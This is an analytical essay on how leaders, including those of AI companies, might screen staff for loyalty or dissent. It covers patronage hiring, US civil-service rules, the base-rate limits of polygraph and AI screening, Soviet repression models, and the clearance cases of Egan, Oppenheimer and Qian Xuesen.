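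La Boétie's remark about the "burning ambition" of a tyrant's helpers fits the Argentine officers well. It fits senior AI engineers less well while rival companies are eager to hire them, because they can refuse distasteful work without ending their careers. Employees who would struggle to find a comparable job are closer to the officers' position.

### Jobs as a reward for support

Leaders who hire supporters may want staff who share their aims, or may only be rewarding past help. In *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020) tried to distinguish these motives in Brazilian local government. They linked employment records from 1997 to 2014 with data on about two million people who had run for local councils or donated to campaigns.

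Supporters of winning parties could differ from other people in many ways, so the researchers focused on mayoral elections with a margin of less than five percentage points. Luck largely decides who wins races that close, so the two sides' supporters should be similar. After the election, about 22.5% of the runner-up's supporters had public jobs. The share was 10.5 percentage points, or 47%, higher among the winner's supporters.

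Shared beliefs do not explain the pattern well. People who had only recently switched to the winning party gained about as much as those who had supported it for years. Supporters also gained nothing in neighbouring municipalities where the same party governed. The more help people had given a party, the better they did, and they tended to lose their jobs when it lost power.

The least competent supporters gained most, judging by their past earnings and education. Among council candidates who had previously worked in the private sector, backing the winner raised the chance of a public job by 15.4 percentage points for the lowest-earning third and 9.5 points for the highest-earning third. For jobs that required a university degree, the gain was 6.9 points for people without one and 5.4 points for those with one. Earnings are an imperfect measure of ability, and only 27% of the candidates had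 private-sector experience before the election. Colonnelli and colleagues also note that an earlier study of ordinary party members in Brazil found no significant sign that less competent members benefited more.

These results are evidence against handing out jobs as rewards, but much weaker evidence against hiring people for their sincere agreement, because Brazilian mayors do not seem to have looked for it.

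### Whether people who agree work better

The best evidence in favour of selecting for agreement comes from the second half of the study by Spenkuch and colleagues. They linked more than 15,000 procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government and oversee the contracts, to about 1.08 million contracts. They then compared each officer's results in years when the president belonged to the officer's party with their results in other years. This removes any fixed difference in ability between Democrats and Republicans.

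When an officer and the president belonged to different parties, cost overruns were higher by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or about 6% relative to the average overrun of 18.6%. The effect was concentrated in contracts worth at least $25,000, where it was 1.8%, or $18,000 on a million-dollar contract. Longer contracts also ran later. Results were similar when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush and when Donald Trump replaced Obama, so the effect does not seem specific to one party.

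Spenkuch and colleagues found little support for ordinary explanations. Officers handled about the same number of contracts, and equally difficult ones, whichever party was in power, and the link between good results and promotion did not change. The researchers favour a "morale effect", in which people try less hard for a leader they disagree with. In a government survey with more than five million responses, employees who were more likely to be Democrats reported more effort and a stronger sense of mission under Democratic presidents. The survey did not ask about party, so the researchers estimated it from each respondent's department, sex and minority status.

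An AI company could reasonably conclude that researchers who share its goals will work harder, especially on complex work that is hard to supervise. But the measured gain is small, and it could easily disappear if selecting for agreement meant hiring weaker candidates, like those who benefited in Brazil. Cost overruns also don't measure the value of having an employee who would refuse a dangerous order.

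### US federal hiring since 2025

The US government has recently tried to question job applicants about its policies and to make career officials easier to remove. In May 2025 the White House and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets personnel rules for federal agencies, published a hiring plan with four short essay questions for applicants to most federal jobs. One asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invited them to discuss one or two that mattered to them. OPM later told agencies not to reject people who left the essays blank. Three unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question was a political loyalty test that violated applicants' freedom of speech.

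The question is easier to defend for someone who will draft energy regulations, and so should be able to explain how to carry out an elected president's energy policy, than for a food inspector, whose work is much the same under any president. The essay is a weak test of loyalty because applicants can easily fake enthusiasm. It may have more effect on who applies, by deterring people who would rather not write it.

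Schedule Policy/Career is a new category of federal post from which the government can remove career officials at will. It covers posts that involve confidential or policy work but are not normally refilled when a new president takes office. Trump ordered its creation on his first day back in office, reviving a 2020 order, and the final rule took effect on 9 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026), an executive order of 3 June moved nearly 8,000 posts into the category, compared with an early estimate of up to 50,000. The posts moved are well under 1% of federal jobs, but many of these officials turn a president's wishes into instructions that others follow, so their refusals matter more than most.

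OPM (2026) says the rule is meant to increase accountability and "democratic responsiveness" and to help agencies manage poor performers better. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* (2026), the rule also states that the president considers "policy resistance" a significant problem. This concern has some basis, since Spenkuch and colleagues cite press accounts from Trump's first term of Environmental Protection Agency staff who refused to comply with directives or leaked confidential information to undermine them. Voters chose the president but not the staff, so it is reasonable to ask why an official should be able to block a lawful policy.

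Critics reply that the rule also removes job protections from officials who give unwelcome advice or object to unlawful orders. Skye Perryman, who heads the legal organisation Democracy Forward, said it "opens the door to politically motivated firings and hirings" (Federal News Network, *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees*, 2026). The Partnership for Public Service, a federal staffing nonprofit, objects that the June order covers lawyers, budget staff and human resources staff far from policymaking, as well as employees of agencies that Congress meant to be independent. Administration officials said that 97% of those affected were in the most senior grades, but Defense One could not confirm this from the 200-page list of posts, which uses internal codes.

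The rule still forbids political discrimination and retaliation against whistleblowers. However, Global Government Forum's *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms* reports that people in these posts can no longer appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, and that their own agency will investigate their whistleblower complaints instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel. An agency head who dismissed someone for honest advice would control the inquiry into the dismissal. The security and performance arguments for the rule do not require that arrangement.

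Unions and public service groups combined two lawsuits against the rule in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026). In another case, Protect Democracy argues in its *Amended Complaint* (2026) that the rule and the June order strip career staff of protections that Congress required. The challengers face a procedural obstacle because the usual requirement to consult the public before making rules applies to federal agencies, not to the president, who decides under the rule which posts to place in the category. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that the requirement would probably still apply to final actions by agencies that carry out the president's directive.

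The administration has separately claimed that Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, allows it to dismiss career officials despite civil service law. If the courts agreed, the administration would hardly need the new category. In June the full federal appeals court that handles many civil service cases agreed to hear a challenge to such dismissals, a step courts reserve for their most important cases, according to Wagner's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026). In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument, writing that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", according to Wagner's *Judge: 'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law* (2026). On 4 December Wagner reported in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of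 immigration judge* (2026) that another judge had since allowed a dismissed immigration judge's case to go ahead.

### What AI companies ask applicants

AI companies also look for people who share their aims, though the public evidence is thin and comes mostly from recruiting pages and candidates. Anthropic's application forms have asked people why they want to work there, and candidates describe a separate interview about values. In 2023 OpenAI listed "AGI focus" first among the values on its careers page. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, and people who thought nobody should build it would have had little reason to apply.

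None of this shows whether the companies prefer obedient applicants. A candidate asked in an interview what would make them resign might say they would leave if the company abandoned its safety commitments. Different companies could count that answer for or against the candidate. Outsiders would need to know who received offers after giving such answers.

Anthropic wants its AI model to refuse to help the company seize power illegitimately, so it would be odd if the company didn't want the same of its staff. Anthropic's higher share of signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" is also consistent with the company attracting people who worry about AI, though signing that statement took little independence.

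Belief in a mission can also make people more compliant. An employee may have joined because they think a careful company must stay ahead of reckless ones. If the chief executive says that running a safety test would let a rival overtake the company, that employee may skip the test because they believe staying ahead is safer. A colleague who joined only for the salary might ask why the company had promised to run it.

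## How accurately disloyalty can be detected

Leaders who doubt what staff say about themselves can test them. Every such test misses some disloyal people and flags others who would have caused no trouble. How often this happens depends on the quality of the test, but even more on how common disloyalty is.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known illustration comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government. Polygraph examiners use heart rate and other bodily responses to judge whether someone is lying.

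A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the trait whom it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom it flags. The base rate is the share of the group that has the trait.

The Council imagined 10,000 government employees, of whom 10 are spies. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies also flags 1,598 of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 16%. Only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people flagged is a spy. If the examiners demand stronger signs of deception, they flag only 39 loyal employees but catch just 2 spies.

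These figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy because they assume an accuracy index of 0.90, while the median in laboratory studies was 0.86. An index of 0.90 means that if you picked one liar and one truthful person at random, the test would rate the liar as more suspicious 90% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Most of the laboratory studies asked people to lie about a specific event, such as a mock crime. The Council expected the polygraph to do worse at screening staff because the questions are vaguer. For example, an honest employee may not be sure whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, whereas a crime suspect knows whether they saw the victim on Monday.

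Honest people can also look guilty because they are nervous. The Council cited evidence that truthful people may respond like liars if others already believe they are guilty. This is a particular problem for employees known to criticize the leadership.

Doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they can usually give patients who screen positive a more accurate test. No such test exists for people who fail a polygraph. The Council therefore advised agencies that use the polygraph for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, never as grounds for action against an employee. If each investigation took one working day, a single investigator would need more than six years to investigate the 1,606 people.

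There is still a security case for testing. The Council thought polygraphs could deter spies from applying and prompt some people to confess. Both effects depend on people believing the test works, whether or not it does. Combining the polygraph with other checks might also help, though the Council found no serious research on this. If a second test had the same error rates but unrelated mistakes, about 256 loyal employees would fail both tests, along with 6 of the 10 spies. But the mistakes would probably be related if, for example, the same anxious people failed both tests.

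### When one employee in five would refuse

Screening is much more accurate when the trait is common. The table shows how many innocent people a test flags for each person it flags correctly, if it catches 80% of the people with the trait. The figures are based on the National Research Council's calculations.

| Share of the group with the trait | Accuracy index 0.90 | Accuracy index 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
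| 1 in 1,000 | 208 | 452 |
| 1 in 100 | 21 | 45 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

Objecting to an order can be far more common than spying. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 employees, 200 of whom would refuse to disable a safety test, and its leaders can detect likely refusers as accurately as the polygraph detected spies in the earlier example. They would flag 160 of the 200 refusers and 128 of the other 800 employees. About 56% of those 288 flags would be correct, compared with half of one percent in the spy example.

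If the leaders dismiss everyone flagged, 712 employees remain, 40 of whom would refuse. Refusers fall from 20% of the staff to about 6%, but the company loses 29% of its workforce, including 128 people who would have carried out the order.

The remaining 40 refusers could still cause the order to fail. If another group of employees would refuse once 5% of their colleagues had, the 40 would be just enough to make that group refuse too. Leaders could avoid most of the wrongful dismissals by using the stricter standard from the spy example, which would flag 40 refusers and only about three other people, but 160 of the remaining 957 employees (17%) would still refuse. And if the test's accuracy index were 0.80 instead of 0.90, catching 160 refusers would mean dismissing about 450 people in all.

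Leaking is probably more common than spying but less common than disagreement. The National Research Council thought that employees disclose classified information without permission, including to their partners, far more often than they commit espionage. A company's board should therefore ask what a screening programme is meant to detect. If it is meant to detect spies and has flagged 50 of the company's 1,000 employees, nearly all of those 50 are likely to be innocent.

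### Why opinions are a poor guide to refusal

The example assumed that the test detects who would refuse, but in practice leaders can only look for signs of what people think or have done. The National Research Council raised a similar problem with testing job applicants, since an examiner has to predict future spying from different behavior, such as past drug use.

Suppose 300 of the 1,000 employees think that disabling the safety test is wrong. Half of them would refuse to do it, while the rest would go along because they have a mortgage or don't want to let their team down. Another 50 employees have no strong opinion now but would refuse when they saw what the order involved. That makes 200 refusers, as before. A test that measured everyone's opinion perfectly would flag 300 people and be wrong about 150 of them. It would catch 75% of the refusers and wrongly flag 19% of the 800 others,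 which is slightly worse than the imperfect test above.

Some employees could not predict whether they would refuse an order, because the decision can depend on how many colleagues have already refused. An engineer who honestly says "I'd do it" in an interview may still refuse six months later, and a lie detector can't help because the engineer did not lie. Investigating further doesn't help much either, because someone who will refuse a future order has not done anything yet, whereas a spy may have left evidence such as payments or secret meetings.

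Employees are also more likely to falsify their preferences once they know that leaders are looking for dissent. The National Research Council warned that trained people may be able to alter their polygraph results, and that people who pose major security threats have the most reason to learn how. An employee needs much less training to hide an opinion.

If half of the 160 refusers whom the test would have caught learn to hide their views, it catches only 80. It still flags 128 people who would have obeyed, assuming they see no need to change their behaviour, so most of the people flagged are innocent. Dismissing everyone flagged leaves refusers at 15% of the staff. It also removes the people who were most open about their doubts and who might have warned leaders about a bad plan.

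### Why a ruler might knowingly punish innocent people

A leader may use a loyalty test despite knowing that it is inaccurate. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) presents a mathematical model of this choice and compares the model with records from Stalin's secret police.

In the model, a share α of the population are enemies who would join a revolt, which succeeds if more than a share θ takes part. The ruler knows both numbers but not who the enemies are. His secret police label each person an enemy or not, and each label is correct with probability ρ. The ruler removes people labelled as enemies until real enemies make up only a share θ of those who remain.

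Let s be the share of labelled people who really are enemies:

s = ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α))

The share of the population that the ruler must remove is then:

m = (α − θ) / (s − θ)

As the labels get worse, s falls and m rises. The table applies the formula to a population of 1,000 people, 200 of them enemies, whose ruler is safe once enemies fall to 10% of the population.

| Labels that are correct | People removed | Enemies among them | Innocent people among them |
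|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 111 | 111 | 0 |
| 80% | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| 70% | 373 | 137 | 236 |

At 80% accuracy, the ruler knowingly removes more people than there are enemies. At 69%, removing everyone the police had labelled an enemy would not quite be enough to make him safe. In the model, the ruler also loses something with each person he removes, so a ruler who needs his people's skills has more reason to look for another way to stay in power. The head of an AI company would be in that position if the staff were hard to replace.

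Gregory and colleagues compared three campaigns. The first began in 1930 against kulaks, or better-off peasants, whom officials could identify fairly easily by their land and livestock. Communist Party leaders rejected regional requests for higher quotas and complained when local officials seized the property of ordinary peasants. About a third of the people the secret police arrested that year were executed or imprisoned.

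The second campaign, the "mass operations" of 1937 and 1938, had much vaguer targets, including "socially dangerous elements". The first quotas covered about 269,000 people. By the end, the authorities had sentenced about 767,000, roughly half of them to death. In 1937, they executed or imprisoned 85% of the people they arrested. In the model, either worse information or more enemies can raise the ratio of convictions to arrests.

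The best evidence that Soviet leaders knowingly accepted mistakes is what they told their subordinates. Stalin urged citizens to report their suspicions even if they were right only 5% of the time. Nikolai Ezhov, who ran the secret police, told officers that it was better for ten innocent people to suffer than for one spy to escape.

The Soviet secret police had far more information in 1937 than in 1930, including reports from about 500,000 informants, but Gregory and colleagues judge that its quality was lower. People denounced neighbours for their own advantage, and prisoners under torture named friends and acquaintances. Some officers chose victims who had large apartments.

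The third campaign targeted ethnic minorities such as Poles and Germans. Gregory and colleagues report in a footnote that the secret police arrested 4,142 people in the Perm region in the operation against Germans, and only 390 of them were German. This undermines their claim that the information for this campaign was extremely good because identity papers recorded nationality. Even a correct record of someone's nationality does not show whether they opposed Stalin.

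The rest of the evidence fits the model only loosely. Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930, which in the model should have meant fewer victims. Gregory and colleagues argue that worse information and a larger number of perceived enemies outweighed his greater security, but they infer that number partly from the size of the quotas, which the model is supposed to explain. They acknowledge that three campaigns can be consistent with the model but cannot prove it. Sonin (2008) makes the same concession in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*.

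Officials' fear may explain much of the killing, even if Stalin made no such calculation. Regional officers competed to exceed their quotas, and an officer who released someone later declared an enemy could be arrested himself. The model leaves out conflicts between a ruler and his subordinates. A milder form of this pressure could arise at a company that judges its security team by how many suspected leakers it finds. The team would have a reason to keep finding them, even if the chief executive did not want innocent people punished.

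Gregory and colleagues also assume in their model that punishing innocent people doesn't create new enemies, though they note that it might. They add that Stalin's secrecy about the campaigns suggests he worried about this. Many of the kulaks who survived the first campaign were bitter opponents by 1937.

### Faster background checks

AI can make screening much cheaper without making it any more accurate. Screening already happens on a large scale. According to ClearanceJobs, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out over 95% of federal background investigations, starts more than 10,000 a day, and continuously vets nearly four million people. Continuous vetting means checking for new information, such as an arrest, while someone holds a clearance, instead of waiting years to reinvestigate them.

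In June 2026 the Pentagon's clearance agency said AI was cutting background-check work from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, 2026). An official said the agency was trying to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and bring the results to a human. *Pentagon clearance agency outlines a narrower but important AI role* (Developments Today) describes this as speeding up routine analysis while people still decide who gets access to classified work.

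Faster checks can let honest applicants start work sooner and give investigators more time for difficult cases, but they aren't evidence that the agency catches more spies or wrongly suspects fewer people. If continuous vetting wrongly flagged even one person in 1,000 each year, that would be nearly 4,000 people.

A false alarm can also do harm before anyone makes a decision about it. ExecutiveGov reports an industry complaint that unresolved alerts have kept some contractors' employees from moving to new positions.

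Human review protects people only if the reviewers have the time and knowledge to disagree with the software. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, 2026). After a watchdog criticised understaffing, the Pentagon turned to AI to vet the China ties of professors it funds. Experts warned that the AI's confusion about research partnerships could mask real espionage unless humans made the final judgment (Sternstein, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, 2026). The staff shortages that encourage agencies to adopt AI also make it doubtful that anyone will check its work properly.

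In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told federal agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that requires stricter risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

### Reading what staff write

Searching staff messages for signs of dissent used to require many readers. If 1,000 employees each write 50 messages a day, someone who reads one every ten seconds for eight hours will get through less than 6% of them. A language model can read them all and look for disapproval expressed without obvious keywords.

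Research on inferring people's political affiliation offers indirect evidence of how accurately disloyalty can be detected. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats from their online writing. The study used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whom the researchers classified by their popularity in a conservative or a Democratic forum. The models were GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

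The researchers measured accuracy with an F1 score, which falls when a model misses people or labels them wrongly. A perfect score is 1, and guessing here would score about 0.5. Given one text at a time, GPT-4o scored 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. In the Reddit data, a "text" combined all of a person's sampled comments in one forum.

GPT-4o did much better when the researchers combined its judgments of several texts by the same person and relied on the ones it was most confident about. It scored 0.75 on Debate.org and 0.83 on Reddit using political texts, and 0.69 and 0.80 using only texts on other subjects. Discussions of religion, science and health were more revealing than discussions of sport or music. Employees who avoid politics at work may therefore still reveal their party.

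GPT-4o was more accurate on single texts than the best conventional machine-learning methods, scoring 0.65 and 0.62 compared with their 0.61 and 0.58, and it didn't need the training examples they did. But there is no sign that it judged people more accurately than human readers could. When Lee and colleagues asked five people to classify Reddit users from a sample of their comments, the readers were right 85% of the time on average, and a majority vote was right 92% of the time. This comparison with GPT-4o is rough because the tasks and measures differed. GPT-4o's clearest advantage over a human reader is that it can assess thousands of people at little cost.

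The task was also easier in the study than it would be at a company, because half of the people were Republicans and half Democrats, and the Reddit users were active partisans whose comments other partisans liked. Most importantly, a person's party is different from their willingness to refuse an order. Republicans and Democrats might both object to skipping a safety test, or both be willing to skip it.

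A generous assumption is that a model could identify future refusers as well as GPT-4o identified the parties of Reddit users, and would be right about 80% of people in each group. In the company with 200 refusers among 1,000 staff, it would flag 160 refusers and 160 of the 800 other employees. This is the 80% case from the model of Stalin's terror, in which half the people removed are innocent. Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o and may do better, but they still cannot find information that isn't in the messages.

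Cheaper screening can also lead to more mistakes, because leaders can afford to screen everyone repeatedly. If a check wrongly flags 1% of innocent employees each time and its errors are unrelated, running it monthly will flag about 11% of them at least once within a year. In practice the errors would probably be related, so the same few people would be flagged again and again, perhaps because they are blunt or sarcastic or write in a second language.

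A company has good reasons to monitor some of its systems. An investigator can confirm or rule out an alert that someone has copied a model's weights, the files that contain what it learned in training. An alert that someone's messages sound disloyal doesn't identify a specific act to check. Once staff know that software is reading their messages for dissent, those with something to hide can also switch to private chats or talk in person, which would make the remaining messages less useful as evidence.

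## Security clearances as a way to exclude dissenters

A government can keep a critic away from sensitive work by revoking their security clearance, without accusing them of anything. If their job requires a clearance, they will lose the job too. Clearance decisions are based on predictions about what someone might do, so officials don't have to prove that the person has done it.

### How people gain and lose a clearance

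In the United States, a person can get a security clearance only if a federal agency or a company with classified contracts sponsors them for work that requires access to classified information. Managers can therefore exclude someone by not putting their name forward. A sponsored candidate fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators then check the answers against records and interview people who know the candidate.

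Trained officials called adjudicators then make the decision. They apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive usually called SEAD-4. Its 13 guidelines cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of computers. Each guideline lists facts that raise concern and facts that reduce it. For example, a close relative abroad may count against a candidate, but matters less if the candidate is unlikely to have to choose between that relative and the United States.

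Adjudicators also consider nine factors, including how serious and recent the conduct was, how old the person was and whether someone could use the conduct to pressure them. They then make an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, and must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. Two honest adjudicators could easily disagree about the same file. A concern under one guideline may be enough to refuse someone a clearance, even if the problem is neither recent nor repeated.

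The allegiance guideline does not disqualify people for criticizing a policy, but it covers "association or sympathy" with people who use illegal means to stop officials from doing their jobs. A hostile adjudicator might stretch that wording to include an employee who defended colleagues' unlawful protest. The guideline on protected information threatens dissenters more directly, because someone who leaks classified evidence of wrongdoing has mishandled a secret, whatever their motive.

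People with clearances remain under continuous vetting. If worrying information turns up, adjudicators consider whether to suspend access while they investigate, and a suspension can begin before the employee has answered the allegation. Delays in the clearance process can also keep people out. A former Department of Homeland Security employee alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for complaints of disability discrimination, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

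An agency that refuses or revokes a clearance must normally follow Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton issued in 1995. The employee receives a written explanation and can request the documents behind it, hire a lawyer, and reply in writing and in person. They can then appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field. Employees of contractors usually get a hearing before an administrative judge.

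On paper, these procedures come close to the standard OHCHR recommends for vetting, except that the appeal panel belongs to the agency that made the decision. The explanation also need only be as detailed as national security permits, and an agency head can withhold any of the procedures by personally certifying that providing it would damage national security. SEAD-4 requires agencies to offer the reviews available under the 1995 order, but it creates no right that an employee can enforce in court.

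### Why courts rarely intervene

The leading case concerns Thomas Egan, a laborer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of convictions for assault and illegal gun possession, two older convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. Egan answered that he had served his sentences and had misread the form, and he supplied favorable reports from his supervisors, but the Navy was not persuaded. It classed every job at the base as sensitive, so it had no other job there to give him, and it removed him from his job before its own appeals board had ruled.

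Egan could appeal his removal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. But the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (Blackmun, 1988) that the Board could review only whether the Navy had actually denied the clearance, whether the job required one and whether Egan had received the procedures he was due. The Board could not review whether the denial was justified. An employee who might have won a hearing on a misconduct charge can therefore lose the job over the same allegation if the agency treats it as a clearance matter.

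Blackmun reasoned that predicting whether someone will compromise secrets takes expertise, and that an outside body cannot decide what margin of error is acceptable. This is fair when the concern is spies, since an agency might sensibly turn away many harmless applicants to keep out one traitor. But deferring to the agency also protects it when it turns away critics and calls them risks.

The Egan ruling is narrower than officials sometimes suggest. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, points out that the case began as a question about what Congress had intended in a statute, but the Court strayed into discussing presidential power. Blackmun also wrote that courts hold back in this area "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so Congress can allow more review.

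Lower courts have nevertheless extended *Egan* to claims that an agency violated the Constitution. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. Lee said the real reasons were his race, his national origin and his constitutionally protected speech. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, Katsas wrote for a federal appeals court that *Egan* barred judges from considering any of these claims.

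Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni's case looks even more like the exclusion of a dissenter. He was a physicist at a laboratory near Pittsburgh that designs reactors for the Navy, and he had publicly criticised the FBI and American foreign policy. In 2008 the Department of Energy revoked his clearance, and a senior official certified that giving him a hearing would harm national security. He lost his job. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that he could not prove retaliation unless judges examined the reasons for the revocation, which they could not do under *Egan*. The public cannot find out whether he was a real risk or lost his career because of his opinions.

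### The loyalty programmes of 1947 and 1953

President Truman created the first general loyalty programme for federal civilians in March 1947, through Executive Order 9835. Investigators checked the names of employees and applicants against FBI files, other government records and a list of organisations that the attorney general considered subversive. If they found anything suspicious, the FBI investigated fully and a loyalty board decided the case. Employees could have a hearing, a lawyer and an appeal to a central Loyalty Review Board, but they often could not learn who had accused them. Dorothy Bailey, a civil servant accused of Communist sympathies, appealed in 1949 and lost her job, although the board's chairman, Seth Richardson, admitted that he did not know who her accusers were either.

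By 1953 the programme had covered about 4.76 million people, and the boards had received roughly 26,000 cases. The government dismissed or refused to hire about 560 people on loyalty grounds. About twelve times as many, roughly 6,800, resigned or withdrew their applications while their cases were open. Some of these 6,800 may have had something to hide, others may have wanted to avoid an expensive and humiliating hearing, and some would have changed jobs anyway.

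The programme was much less successful at finding spies. Richardson told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that some three million checks and 10,000 full investigations had produced no evidence of espionage. There were spies in the government, however. The FBI identified Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee, through decoded Soviet telegrams and arrested her in 1949 while she was meeting a Soviet official. The Loyalty Review Board also cleared William Remington, a Commerce Department economist, after a former Soviet courier said he had given her information. A jury later convicted him of perjury for denying it. The programme may have deterred some spies or led them to resign, but nobody can count those cases.

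In 1951 Truman lowered the standard for dismissal from reasonable grounds to believe that an employee was disloyal to reasonable doubt about the employee's loyalty. The change affected the diplomat John Service, who had reported from wartime China that the Communists were likely to gain power and had criticised the government that Washington supported. The security case against him had some basis, because in 1945 he had lent copies of his reports to the editor of a left-wing magazine. The State Department's board cleared him repeatedly, but the Loyalty Review Board then found reasonable doubt, and the department dismissed him the same day. The diplomats who remained could see that a colleague had lost his job after making an unwelcome forecast that proved correct.

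Eisenhower replaced the programme in April 1953 with Executive Order 10450. The order abolished the central review board, let agency heads decide cases, and made loyalty only one part of a wider test that also covered drinking, dishonesty and "sexual perversion". Employing someone now had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", and the standard for clearances today uses almost the same phrase. In January 1954 Eisenhower told Congress that more than 2,200 employees had left under the new standards. That figure included resignations and did not separate suspected Communists from people who left for other reasons, such as drinking. A common estimate for both programmes, from 1947 to 1956, is about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations.

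### The removal of gay employees

Gay men and lesbians were among the main victims of the wider test. The State Department had already disclosed in February 1950 that it had removed 91 of them. Later that year a Senate subcommittee called gay employees security risks, mainly because foreign agents could blackmail them. Its chief example was Alfred Redl, an Austrian intelligence officer who had spied for Russia before the First World War. Estimates of how many people lost federal jobs over the following decades range from about 5,000 to tens of thousands, including around 1,000 at the State Department. The estimates are imprecise because many people resigned quietly.

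The argument that gay employees were vulnerable to blackmail was partly circular, since foreign agents could threaten to expose them largely because the government would dismiss anyone exposed. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the Army Map Service dismissed in 1957, appealed to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear his case in 1961. The Civil Service Commission dropped the general ban on gay employees in 1975, but agencies kept treating homosexuality as a reason to refuse clearances for years. Clinton's 1995 order ended that, and SEAD-4 now forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation.

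Most of these employees had not opposed any policy. But a government could have used the same process to remove dissenters, because Executive Order 10450 let agencies exclude people for traits that had little connection to espionage, and anyone who fought the accusation revealed it to their family and future employers.

### Robert Oppenheimer

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, and after the war chaired the committee that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) on science. In October 1949, two months after the Soviet Union's first atomic test, the committee advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Its members doubted that the existing design would work and feared a weapon with no limit on its destructive power. In January 1950, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead.

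In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to secrets, and the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December. Of the 24 allegations against him, 23 concerned his left-wing associations, including Communist relatives and friends, and the other concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

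The most serious allegation concerned a 1943 conversation in which a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told Oppenheimer about a way to pass information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer rejected the idea but waited months before reporting it, then gave security officers a false account. Any adjudicator today would treat that as a serious concern. But the government had known about it for years, and the AEC had the file when it cleared him in 1947.

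A three-man board heard the case for about four weeks in April and May 1954. Oppenheimer had lawyers and witnesses, but the AEC's lawyer could read FBI files that the defence was not allowed to see, and the FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed on what he discussed with his lawyers. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his attitude to the hydrogen bomb disturbed the majority. The AEC upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The commissioners in the majority cited his associations and defects in his character, and said they did not hold his advice on the bomb against him.

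The physicist Isidor Rabi pointed out at the hearing that officials who did not want Oppenheimer's advice could simply have stopped asking for it. Nor was removing him necessary to build a hydrogen bomb, since the United States had already tested its first hydrogen device in 1952. Revoking his clearance ended his influence over later decisions and showed other government scientists that advice given in good faith could appear in a list of charges years later. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos protested, but the laboratory continued to design weapons.

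Oppenheimer died in 1967. In December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the AEC had broken its own rules in reaching it.

### Qian Xuesen

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, advised the military during the Second World War, and went to Germany in 1945 to question German missile engineers. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

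FBI agents questioned the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen in June 1950 about social gatherings in Pasadena in the late 1930s, which they believed were meetings of a Communist Party cell. He denied having been a member. The military withdrew his clearance, which cut him off from much of his research, and he decided to return to China. Customs officers then seized his luggage, including about 800 kilograms of papers, and the immigration service held him for two weeks. Officials ordered his deportation as a former Communist but would not let him leave, because he knew too much. He spent five years under surveillance in Los Angeles before the government let him go in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China.

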